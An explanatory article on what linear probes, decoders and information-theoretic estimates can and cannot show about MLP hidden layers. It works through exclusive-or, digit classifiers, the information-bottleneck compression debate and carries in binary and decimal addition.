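# What probes and decoders show about the hidden layers of multi-layer perceptrons

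## Hidden layers, probes, and four things a successful readout might mean

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a simple kind of neural network that passes numbers through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are right, but nobody specifies what the hidden layers should compute. Researchers often use probing to find out what information these layers contain. They pick a quantity of interest, such as the digit in an image or the carry in a sum, and train a second model to predict it from a hidden layer alone. If the second model succeeds, the hidden layer is evidently related to that quantity, but it is hard to say exactly how.

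Each layer of an MLP computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets (the biases), and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Each unit multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds up the products and its bias, and applies σ to the sum. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the extra layers would add nothing, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear. The numbers in h are the layer's activations, and they become the input to the next layer.

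The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a modest digit classifier with 784 inputs (one per pixel), one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and 10 outputs. The hidden layer uses 401,920 weights and biases to turn each image into 512 activations, and a person can learn very little from reading either list of numbers.

### How a probe works

To probe a network, researchers first train it on its task and then freeze its weights. They run a set of examples through it and record each example's activations with the true value of the target, the quantity the probe should predict. They then fit the probe on some of these pairs and score it on the rest.

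Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing the thing they measure. Each probe is a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), with its own weights W and biases b. It computes a weighted sum of the activations h for each possible label, adds a bias, and uses softmax to turn the results into probabilities. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a false optimum, and a researcher can't blame a poor score on an unlucky run.

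Scoring on fresh examples matters because a probe with many inputs can fit its training set without finding a pattern that holds for other examples. Alain and Bengio studied Inception v3, a large image classifier whose early layers produce a few million activations per image. To limit this overfitting, they gave their probes only a random subset of the activations.

Probes differ in what they predict. A label probe chooses among categories. A regression probe predicts a number, usually without a softmax, and is typically scored by R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for (1 is perfect). A decoder produces a more complex output, such as the original image, a whole board position or a sentence. Decoders tend to be large and nonlinear, which makes it harder to tell how much of the output came from the activations and how much from the decoder's training.

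Whatever the type, the score depends on more than the hidden layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as a function of the probe, the network and the training data for each. He then imagines an experiment that yields 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which can't be answered without something to compare it with.

### The exclusive-or example

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has two input bits, a and b. Their exclusive or, a XOR b, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is the simplest Boolean function that a network without a hidden layer cannot compute. The university course text *The XOR Problem* says that result helped cause a slump in neural-network research from roughly 1969 to 1986.

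A linear probe on the raw bits fails for the same reason. Suppose the probe outputs "yes" whenever w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero. For it to output "no" on (0, 0) and (1, 1), c and w₁ + w₂ + c must both be negative, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, is negative. For it to output "yes" on (1, 0) and (0, 1), w₁ + c and w₂ + c must both be positive, but their sum is also w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which can't be both negative and positive. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. Linear regression does even worse. Its best fit over the four cases gives both bits zero weight and predicts 0.5 every time, for an R² of 0.

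Now put a hidden layer in between. Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reproduce the standard construction in their lecture slides, from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. It needs two ReLU units that differ only in their bias:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | a XOR b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2·h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
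| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column equals the third. A weighted sum of the two activations gives the answer exactly, so a linear probe on the hidden layer gets every case right and a regression probe reaches an R² of 1. The input also determines XOR, so these results don't show that the hidden layer "contains" XOR and the input does not.

A nonlinear probe can also get every case right from the raw bits, because with two ReLU units of its own it can learn h₁ and h₂, or anything equivalent. A researcher who used only nonlinear probes would find perfect scores at both the input and the hidden layer, and couldn't tell that the layer had done anything. This is easy to see in a network with two hidden units, but in a network with thousands, the researcher could take the same perfect score as evidence of something the network had learned, when the probe had learned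 it instead.

(With only four possible inputs a probe could also memorise the table, since there is nothing new to test it on. Experiments get around this by hiding the relevant bits among irrelevant ones. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, use strings of 32 bits, of which the network has to ignore most.)

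### Present, easy to read, put there by training, used

People take a good probe score to support at least four different claims: that the information is present in the layer, that it is easy to read there, that training put it in that form, and that the network uses it. Papers have not always distinguished these claims. Belinkov found some that referred to the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a representation, often without defining the term precisely, and some that treated a good score as evidence of how the network performs its task.

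Presence is the weakest of these claims, and for an MLP it comes close to being empty. A layer is a deterministic function: x fixes h, and nothing else gets in. So h cannot carry anything about a target T that x did not carry already. The formal statement is the data processing inequality,

I(T; h) ≤ I(T; x)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A layer can preserve information about a target, lose some of it, or change its form. It can never add any.

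The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network keeps all the information about one target, in a new form, and loses some about another. If the four inputs are equally likely, the raw bits together carry 1 bit of information about a XOR b, and so do the activations. But the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations, so half of the time which bit was on can't be determined from the hidden layer, and the information about a alone drops from 1 bit to half a bit.

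In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of vectors. They assumed that no two sentences get the same vectors, which makes the mapping reversible. The vectors then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence did, and no probe is needed to establish this. They argued that learning the task from the activations is the same thing as showing that the activations contain the information, so the usual worry that the probe may have "just learned the task" rests on a false contrast. Against common advice, they also concluded that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. Subtracting a probe's average log loss from the initial uncertainty about the target gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe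 gives a tighter bound.

This is correct as information theory, but it misses the only thing the hidden layer does for XOR in the exclusive-or network, which is to turn a linear probe from useless to perfect while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that ease of extraction is what the field should study, and said they knew of almost no attempt to define it. It also affected their own measurements. On Turkish part-of-speech tags, their estimate gave BERT less information than a simple word-by-word embedding, which the theory rules out under their assumptions. They attributed this to the difficulty of approximating the necessary functions from a finite training set. Actual probes therefore measure how readable the information is, even when researchers intend to measure only how much there is.

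Alain and Bengio illustrated this point by printing a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph would help a person decide whether to run from the lion.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. Choose a family V of predictors, for instance all linear probes. Let H_V(T) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach without seeing the activations, and H_V(T | h) the lowest it can reach when it sees them. The usable information is the difference:

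I_V(h → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | h)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. If V is restricted, the inequality can fail, so computation can create usable information. Decryption is their example. The encrypted message and the plain text have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, but only the plain text helps a reader with limited computing power. If V is the family of linear probes, the raw inputs in the exclusive-or example hold 0 bits of usable information about XOR and the hidden layer holds 1. For a linear predictor with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information is R² multiplied by the target's variance.

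This seems the better account of what probes are for. *Conditional probing* (2021) also supports it against Pimentel and colleagues, arguing that a representation does useful "work" when it makes information more accessible, and that estimating mutual information was never the goal. On this account, though, how easy information is to read depends on the probe, and the definition doesn't favour linear probes over any other family. For an MLP, there is at least a decent reason to start with linear probes. Every unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so the next layer can read in one step whatever a linear probe can.

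So the claim that a layer makes something easy to read needs a comparison, most obviously with the same probe on the raw input (the raw-input baseline). It also needs a check on what the probe can learn by itself, such as a control task with random labels. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a property that is "computable from" a representation from one that the representation encodes in some meaningful sense. A strong nonlinear probe may show only that the property is computable. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of concluding that XOR is missing from the two raw bits because a linear probe fails on them.

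Even if the comparison with the input comes out well, it does not show that training had anything to do with the result. The probe scores perfectly on the exclusive-or network above, whose weights came from a textbook rather than from training. The effect of training can be checked against an untrained-network baseline, which is the same probe on a network of the same shape with random weights. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, one of the targets was the value of one of the 32 input bits, and a linear readout recovered it with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained MLP. Training could therefore account for at most two percentage points of a perfect score on the trained version.

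Most readers care most about whether the network uses the information, but a probe score is poor evidence that it does. If we keep the two hidden units and change the output layer so that the network outputs a + b, the number of ones, then the output is just h₁ and h₂ gets a weight of zero. The probe doesn't depend on the output layer, so it still computes h₁ − 2·h₂ and recovers XOR perfectly, even though the network doesn't use XOR.

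Trained networks can also keep information that doesn't help them predict the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained five-layer MLPs on 32-bit inputs in which half the bits carried an easy feature and the other half a difficult one. Even when the easy feature was unrelated to the label, they could use the last hidden layer to decode the value of a single bit from that half with around 80% accuracy. To show that a network uses information that can be decoded from it, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted.

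Small networks are useful for distinguishing these claims because the experimenter wrote the task and therefore knows the true variables, can often try every input, and can inspect every weight to see whether the output depends on a given unit. But even complete knowledge of the task does not tell the experimenter what the hidden units will hold. *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a network with two hidden units for the rule "if x then y, else z". Someone building it by hand would make one unit for "x and y" and another for "not x, and z". Training instead produced one unit that is large only when x and y are both on, and another, ReLU(2.47x + 0.00002y − 2.74z + 2.74), that is close to zero when "not x, and z" is true and active in every other case. The network's output is correct to within 1%. Other training runs can end with quite different weights.

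## Digit classifiers: what becomes readable from layer to layer

Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in 2016 to study what depth does for a network. A classifier's output layer is linear, so the earlier layers have to get the data into a form that a linear classifier can handle. To find out whether this happens suddenly or gradually, Alain and Bengio attached a probe to every layer and trained each one to predict the same labels as the network.

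Training normally sends an error signal backwards from the output to adjust the weights. Alain and Bengio blocked this signal where each probe met the network, so a probe's errors changed only the probe. A probe fitted this way describes the network at one moment of training, and researchers have to refit it as the network changes. Once training is over, they can save the activations to disk and fit the probe on those, which is much faster. With ResNet-50, a large image classifier, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through the network but read the activations for 6,000 a second from disk.

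The main small example was a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers. Before the network was trained, the probes' error on test images already fell from 8% to 2% through the network, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), the error fell from each step to the next, except at the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly.

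Random weights alone therefore removed three quarters of the probe's errors, and only the improvement beyond that can be attributed to training. Random layers don't always help, though. Alain and Bengio also built an untrained MLP with 32 layers of 128 units and gave it toy data with two classes that a linear probe could separate perfectly at the input. Over 100 repetitions, the average error rose with depth towards 50%, which is chance level. The error could not have fallen in this test, because the probe made no errors on the raw data. But the two results show that an untrained-network baseline has to use the same architecture and data as the trained network.

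In Inception v3, trained for two weeks to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the error fell almost steadily from the first probe to the last. But each probe used only 1,000 randomly chosen activations, which was a quarter of the smallest layer and about 0.2% of a layer with 426,320. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that this gave some layers an unfair advantage. Small layers tend to be near the output, so the sampling may have exaggerated the trend.

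Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability increases with depth. Training directly requires separability only at the last layer. They called the increase in earlier layers an indirect consequence of this requirement, and thought the regularity deserved a deeper explanation. However, some MLPs trained on synthetic tasks show no such progression, and probes can be accurate even on networks that have memorised wrong labels.

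### The network with an idle half

Alain and Bengio also wanted to show that probes can find faults, so they deliberately built a bad network with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, far more than MNIST needs. The units were leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Ordinary training failed on this network. In their experiments, training started to break down at a depth of about 64 layers.

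The researchers then added a shortcut that fed the original image into layer 64, alongside the output of layer 63. This let the second half of the network learn like a separate network half as deep. They thought the first half might start learning later.

With the shortcut, the network trained, but the probes showed a problem that its falling error did not. At the start, the probe error rose with depth, dropped at layer 64, where the shortcut brought the image in again, and then rose once more. As training went on, only the second half of the network became useful. Even after long training, Alain and Bengio found no useful signal passing through layers 1 to 63, although the weights there weren't zero.

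The information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read, as with the raw bits in the exclusive-or example. But the diagnosis is probably right, because layer 64, like the probe, begins with a weighted sum, and it received the clean image alongside the scrambled output of layer 63. Replacing layer 63's output with a constant and checking whether the network's error changed would test the diagnosis directly.

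Alain and Bengio got the whole network to train with a different repair. They removed the shortcut and attached an extra classifier at every 16th layer. Unlike probes, these classifiers sent their errors back into the network. The probes showed the improvement spreading from the early layers to the later ones.

### Measuring information directly

The data processing inequality led Alain and Bengio to give up on information theory as a way to describe layers. Another group saw the loss of information as the interesting part. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that a good layer keeps what the input reveals about the label and discards everything else. If X is the input, Y the label and T a hidden layer, the ideal layer minimises

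I(X; T) − β·I(T; Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit of compression. This trade-off is called the information bottleneck. They plotted the two quantities against each other and followed each layer's path through the plot, the "information plane", as training progressed.

Most of the networks were small MLPs, typically with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The activation function was tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Each input was 12 bits, so there were 4,096 possible patterns, and a yes-or-no rule determined the label. The experiments used 50 networks trained from different random starting weights.

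The paths had two phases. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. In the compression phase, which lasted thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed these phases to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each weight update from a small random batch of examples. Early on, the updates from different batches point in similar directions. Once the error is small, they mostly point in different directions, and the weights drift at random. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this drift removes details of the input that the task doesn't need. They believed that compression was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting, and suggested that it could explain the success of deep learning.

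### How the bins can create compression

To estimate the information in a layer, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with the number of its bin. Each input pattern then gives the layer a code, such as (3, 28, 15) for a layer of three units. If pᵢ is the share of patterns with code i, the estimate of I(X; T) is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is 12 bits if all 4,096 patterns get different codes and 0 if they all get the same one. To estimate I(T; Y), they counted how often each code occurred with each label.

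Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using an estimator that assumes a little noise in the activations instead of sorting them into bins.

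A single unit shows why. Suppose it receives one of eight equally likely inputs, x = ±1, ±2, ±3 or ±4, and outputs tanh(wx), where the weight w grows during training. The table compares it with a ReLU unit. The ReLU unit's bins follow Saxe and colleagues' method, which divides the range from the lowest to the highest activation reached during training (here 0 to 8) into 100 equal bins.

| Weight w | tanh outputs for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Estimate, tanh | Estimate, ReLU |
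|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.29, 0.54, 0.72, 0.83 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.96, 0.995, 0.999 | 1.81 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 0.96, 0.999, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The tanh estimate rises and then falls, although the unit loses no information. In every row, its eight outputs differ from one another, so the exact output always identifies the input and the true mutual information stays at 3 bits. At w = 2, the outputs for the four positive inputs all fall in the top bin, which starts at 0.933, and those for the four negative inputs all fall in the bottom bin, so the bin shows only the sign of x. If the sign is the label, the unit appears to have lost everything except the label, as the theory predicts. The ReLU unit does lose information, because it outputs zero for every negative input, but that loss is present from the start.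 Its positive outputs only move further apart as w grows, so the estimate never falls.

Saxe and colleagues analyzed the same mechanism for a unit with normally distributed inputs. They also explained that the weights of a tanh network have to grow because tanh is almost linear near zero, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function.

If the bins cause the compression, changing them should remove it. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly along each unit's input instead of its output, so that each bin covers a narrower range of outputs where tanh flattens out. Compression vanished from most layers. When they used the full precision of the computer's numbers, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest, last layers dipped near the end, when some activations got so close to ±1 that the computer rounded them to the same value.

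They also tested the theory's other claims. Tanh networks compressed just as much when each update used the whole training set, which removes the random drift that was supposed to cause compression. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed while it overfitted. Two linear networks never compressed, yet one generalised well and the other badly.

One part of the original intuition held up. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. Its hidden layer lost information about the noise inputs while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. The layer's total information about the input showed no compression, so measuring only the total would have missed this loss.

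### What the estimate measures instead

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, agreed that the original measurements could not show a loss of information. In a tanh network without noise, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite if the inputs are continuous and, for almost all weights, constant if they are discrete, so training can't change it. They still considered the falling curves meaningful, because the binned estimate falls when many inputs end up close together and therefore measures clustering.

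Adding a small amount of random noise to every hidden unit, during training as well as measurement, makes the mutual information meaningful, because very fine differences between activations are then actually lost. A noisy tanh network with the original architecture compressed as inputs from the same class gathered into tight groups. Constraining the weights to keep the units away from the flat ends of tanh removed both the groups and the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression makes networks generalise.

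They also disputed the claim that only activation functions that flatten out at both ends can compress. They built a two-unit leaky ReLU network in which the information fell as inputs merged, although they chose its starting weights to show the effect clearly. In the full-sized network, ordinary ReLU units hardly compressed.

A linear probe can easily separate the classes when each forms a tight group, so measuring clustering comes closer to what Alain and Bengio measured than counting lost bits does.

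Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed about twenty such studies and came to a similar view. Compression in these plots usually fits a geometric explanation, in which activations shrink or cluster. Plots made with different estimators aren't comparable, even when their axes have the same labels, so many of the apparent contradictions between studies weren't real. Geiger also found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it.

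Some of the estimates in the review cannot be true values of mutual information. In one MLP, the estimate rose from a layer of two units to the layer of twelve after it, but under the data processing inequality, mutual information cannot increase from one layer to the next. The estimate rose because the wider layer had more bins to spread its inputs over. In another study, the last layer of an MNIST network with 96.93% accuracy was estimated to have only about 1 bit of information about the digit, but accuracy that high requires roughly 3 bits.

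Real compression is possible in networks whose units output only two values, because their mutual information is finite. But Geiger found no support for two separate phases in these networks either. In one study, fitting and compression happened together, and in another, which calculated the information exactly, there was no compression phase.

### How researchers pose the question now

*Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (Armano, 2025) is a position paper with no experiments. It examines what happens to relevant and irrelevant information at each layer, rather than searching for two phases. Its main tool is a two-by-two table that divides the information in the input by whether it helps predict the label and whether the layer keeps it. The irrelevant information that remains is H(T | Y), the uncertainty about the layer once the label is known. The relevant information lost is H(Y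 | T) − H(Y | X), which is how much more uncertain the label is given the layer than given the input.

For the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network, the table looks like this:

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to a XOR b | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Relevant to a XOR b | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The layer merges (0, 1) with (1, 0), but it still distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1), which the task doesn't require.

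Armano proposes that training should minimise a weighted sum of the irrelevant information kept and the relevant information lost, and shows that this is nearly the same goal as the information bottleneck. The network is likely to learn by rote if all the weight is on keeping relevant information, and to give the same answer to every input if all the weight is on removing irrelevant information. He attributes fitting to the weight updates and compression mostly to the architecture, since layers usually get narrower towards the output, and he expects fitting and compression to happen together. Saxe and colleagues' experiment with noise inputs also suggests that they do.

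The table doesn't solve the measurement problem, because its entries still depend on the choice of bins, as the earlier estimates did. Armano assumes that the activations have already been sorted into bins and treats the information lost in binning as noise from the network, while acknowledging that a standard MLP is deterministic. Like mutual information, the table also doesn't measure how easy the answer is to read, so its relevant row would be the same for the raw input.

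In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) trained a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from its output, rather than estimating mutual information. They scored the reconstruction by R² and tested nine convolutional networks trained on photographs. In seven of them, the score fell from about 1 in the first layer whose filters cover more than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. When they repeated the measurement with random weights in each layer, they found that the effect of training differed between architectures. Larger decoders recovered more from layers that reduce their input to fewer numbers, so the scores are lower bounds on what those layers preserve.

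## Binary addition: a carry that the probe can compute for itself

In the digit experiments, the probes predicted the same labels as the network. Arithmetic also gives researchers intermediate steps to look for, because there is a standard way of doing it. The schoolbook method for adding two binary numbers goes through the columns from right to left. If the rightmost column is position 0, aₖ and bₖ are the two bits in position k, and cₖ is the carry into that position, then

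sₖ = aₖ XOR bₖ XOR cₖ

cₖ₊₁ = 1 if at least two of aₖ, bₖ and cₖ are 1, and 0 otherwise

The output bit sₖ is the parity of the three bits, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The adding circuit in *Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection* (2026) relies on this fact. Each carry depends on the one before it, so a single carry can propagate through the whole number.

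Casey Primozic (2023), in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, trained an MLP to add two eight-bit numbers and hoped it would learn something like this procedure. The network had 16 inputs, one per bit, with −1 standing for 0. It had only eight outputs, so it had to drop the ninth bit of any sum above 255. The correct answer to 11111111 + 00000001 was therefore 00000000, and the schoolbook method has to carry through every column to get it. Primozic thought this might take at least eight layers.

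Three layers were enough. The network had hidden layers of 12 and 10 units and an output layer of 8, with 422 weights and biases in total. Some training runs at this size produced perfect solutions. Primozic checked accuracy on 32,385 input combinations, described in the post as all the possible ones, but two eight-bit numbers can form 65,536 ordered pairs. There are 32,385 ways to pick two different values out of 255, so Primozic probably tested each pair in only one order and missed some pairs altogether.

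The first layer used an activation function that Primozic designed. Its graph looks like one cycle of a flattened sine wave, and it lets a single unit compute XOR. The other layers used tanh. In *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, an earlier post about the same network, Primozic reported that networks of this size with tanh in every layer never learned the task.

To make the weights easier to interpret, Primozic repeatedly rounded those that were close to values such as 0, 0.25 or 1 and let training continue. In the first layer, the weights within a unit roughly doubled from one bit to the next, and corresponding bits of the two numbers had weights of about the same size. For example, one unit has weights of about 0.125, 0.25, 0.47 and 1 (ignoring signs) for the four lowest bits of each number, and zero for the rest. The weighted sum turns the two strings of bits into one quantity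 that tracks the total of the two numbers. Primozic compared this to a digital-to-analog converter, the circuit that turns the bits of a sound file into a voltage.

The activation function then turns that quantity into a wave. As a total increases by 1 at a time, its bit in position k switches between 0 and 1 every 2ᵏ steps, so a wave with the right period has roughly the shape of an output bit. Primozic plotted several units and found waves with periods of 4, 8 and 32. The later layers combined the waves, and tanh flattened them until the outputs were close to −1 or 1.

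In this account, the network does not compute a carry and pass it to the next column. It weights each bit by its place value, which handles all the carries at once, so a long chain of them is no harder than a short one. Primozic inferred this method from the weights and plots, which is fairly good evidence in a network this small. When Primozic replaced the first layer's activation function with an ordinary sine, the network learned much the same solution, and similar patterns appeared in every training run. But a wave-shaped activation function favours this method, so the result is little evidence of how a ReLU network would add.

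### The carry as a linear threshold

A linear probe can predict a carry with 100% accuracy from the input bits alone, without a network. The same score from a probe trained on a hidden layer of an adding network is therefore not enough to conclude that the network uses the schoolbook method.

The carry into position k depends only on the k columns to its right. The bits in those columns form two numbers of at most 2ᵏ − 1 each, so their total is at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2. A total below 2ᵏ fits into the k columns, and nothing carries. A larger total carries exactly 1, because it never reaches twice 2ᵏ. So cₖ is 1 exactly when

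(a₀ + b₀) + 2(a₁ + b₁) + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹(aₖ₋₁ + bₖ₋₁) ≥ 2ᵏ

The left side is a weighted sum of the input bits, so a linear probe can compute the carry with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and a bias of ½ − 2ᵏ to put the threshold between two whole numbers. Writing 0 as −1, as Primozic did, changes the weights and the bias but not the conclusion. The table checks the rule on four sums of two-bit numbers.

| Sum | In binary | a₀ + b₀ | Carry into position 1 (needs 2) | a₀ + b₀ + 2(a₁ + b₁) | Carry into position 2 (needs 4) |
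|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 1 | 11 + 01 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 + 1 | 10 + 01 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 + 2 | 10 + 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 + 1 | 01 + 01 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For 3 + 1, both totals reach their thresholds, so both carries are 1 and the answer is 100, binary for 4. In the schoolbook method, the second carry depends on the first, but the probe computes each in one step. Its weights follow the same doubling pattern as those in Primozic's first layer, but the probe uses a threshold instead of the wave.

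Chen, Oliveira and Servedio (2015), in *Addition is exponentially harder than counting for shallow monotone circuits*, note that a single weighted threshold gate can decide whether several N-bit numbers add up to at least 2ᴺ, which for two numbers is the final carry. The gate's weights have to grow exponentially with N. If each gate can instead only count how many of its inputs are 1, a two-layer circuit for the final carry needs a number of connections that grows exponentially with the square root of N. So a linear probe, though easy to fit, can do quite a lot of computing through its choice of weights.

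The probe can be highly accurate even without exactly the right weights. Suppose the input bits are random and the probe uses only the three columns just to the right of position k. These columns determine the carry unless the two bits differ in all three, which happens one time in eight. In those cases, guessing "no carry" is correct at least half the time, so the probe is right on at least 15 of every 16 sums.

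Output bits are much harder for a linear probe. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* notes that a linear rule can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two bits. The exceptions are XOR and its opposite, XNOR, which is 1 when the two bits are equal. If we fix all the bits to the right of position k, the carry into it is fixed too, and the output bit is aₖ XOR bₖ when the carry is 0 and aₖ XNOR bₖ when it is 1. Either way, a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right, so it can't score above 75% over all inputs. A softmax probe fitted to all inputs would perform at chance, because no single input bit is correlated with the output bit and the best fit sets every weight to zero.

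A linear probe that reads an output bit from a hidden layer shows that the layer has transformed the input. This result is expected in the last hidden layer of a network that adds correctly, because the output layer also reads those activations linearly.

### The raw-input baseline

The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to compare the probe's score with the raw-input baseline. For the carry, the baseline is 100%, so no hidden layer can beat it. For an output bit, the baseline is at most 75%, so a hidden layer could do better.

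Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts such comparisons on a common scale. The "floor" is the R² that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, the "ceiling" is the R² that the full input allows, and the gap between them is the "headroom". A probe's normalised score is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's floor restricts the information available to the predictor, whereas the raw-input baseline restricts the predictor to the same kind of probe. In both comparisons, a probe cannot improve on a baseline that leaves no headroom. When Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, the R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

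Garg also calculated floors for published probes of language models. One study decoded places' locations from a model's activations. For places around the world, fragments of the names alone gave an R² of 0.61, and the published probes recovered 63–77% of the headroom above that. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 for a smaller model and 0.36 for a larger one, so it is impossible to tell from those scores whether the probes found a map of the city or clues in the names. In another study, probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 92–98%.

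Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can hide a real contribution, as *Conditional probing* points out. Suppose the target is the carry out of a column, the baseline probe sees only that column's two bits, and a hidden unit holds only the carry in. If all eight combinations are equally likely, a linear probe gets 75% from the two bits and 75% from the hidden unit, so the difference is zero. A linear probe given all three gets 100%, because the carry out is 1 whenever they add up to at least 2. *Conditional probing* recommends giving the second probe the baseline and the activations together, which here shows a gain of 25 percentage points. If the baseline were the whole input, the gain for any carry would be zero.

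If a probe scores the same on the hidden layer as on the raw input, the network may still compute carries. The probe would give the same results for a network that computed each carry in a separate unit as for one that merely copied its input. If the probe scores higher on the hidden layer, researchers still need an untrained-network baseline to credit training and an intervention to show that the network uses the probe's target. The comparison with the raw input is less informative for powerful nonlinear probes, because they can decode both carries and output bits almost perfectly from the raw input.

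### Carries in transformers

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a larger network that learned to add three-digit decimal numbers very accurately. The network is a transformer, which takes in a sequence of symbols, moves information between positions with attention, and processes it at each position with MLPs. It had 599,296 parameters and three blocks, each with four attention heads (separate units for moving information).

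The author trained linear probes on the model's activations and tested them on held-out sums. The probes decoded each output digit perfectly at the position just before the model wrote it. They also decoded what the author calls "the harder carry variables" almost perfectly. The author reports no raw-input baseline for these probes.

Carries are easier than output digits for a linear probe on the whole input to read, though they may well be harder for the network to compute. The derivation above also works for decimal numbers, with powers of ten in place of powers of two. Even if the input represents each digit as an arbitrary symbol, a probe can give the symbol 7 in the tens column a weight of 70. The probe can't read most output digits this way. In the units column, 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 both give 0, while 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 both give 5, which leads to the same contradiction as XOR. The exception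 is the leading 1 of a four-digit answer, which is itself a carry.

For a transformer, however, a baseline that is given the whole sum can be too strict. A probe usually reads the activations at a single position, where the input may be only an equals sign. If the probe can decode a carry from that position, attention must have moved information about the digits to it, but the probe may still have computed the carry itself.

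The author did not treat the probe scores as evidence that the model used what the probes decoded. The author next used activation patching, copying an activation from one sum into the model's run on another and letting the run finish. Patching some attention components had strong, specific effects on the answer. The author then fixed the list of candidate mechanisms and tested them on sums that had not been used to find them. To pass, a mechanism had to work in both directions and leave unrelated digits unchanged. Some passed and others failed, including some that had seemed to match the arithmetic closely. Patching changes the model's own output, so a probe that does the adding itself can't produce these effects.

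The author does not claim to have found the model's circuit for addition, and concludes that explaining an activation coherently is a much lower standard than predicting what the model will do. The author argues that if a coherent explanation can be wrong about a carry, researchers should be especially careful when claiming that a model represents deception or intent.

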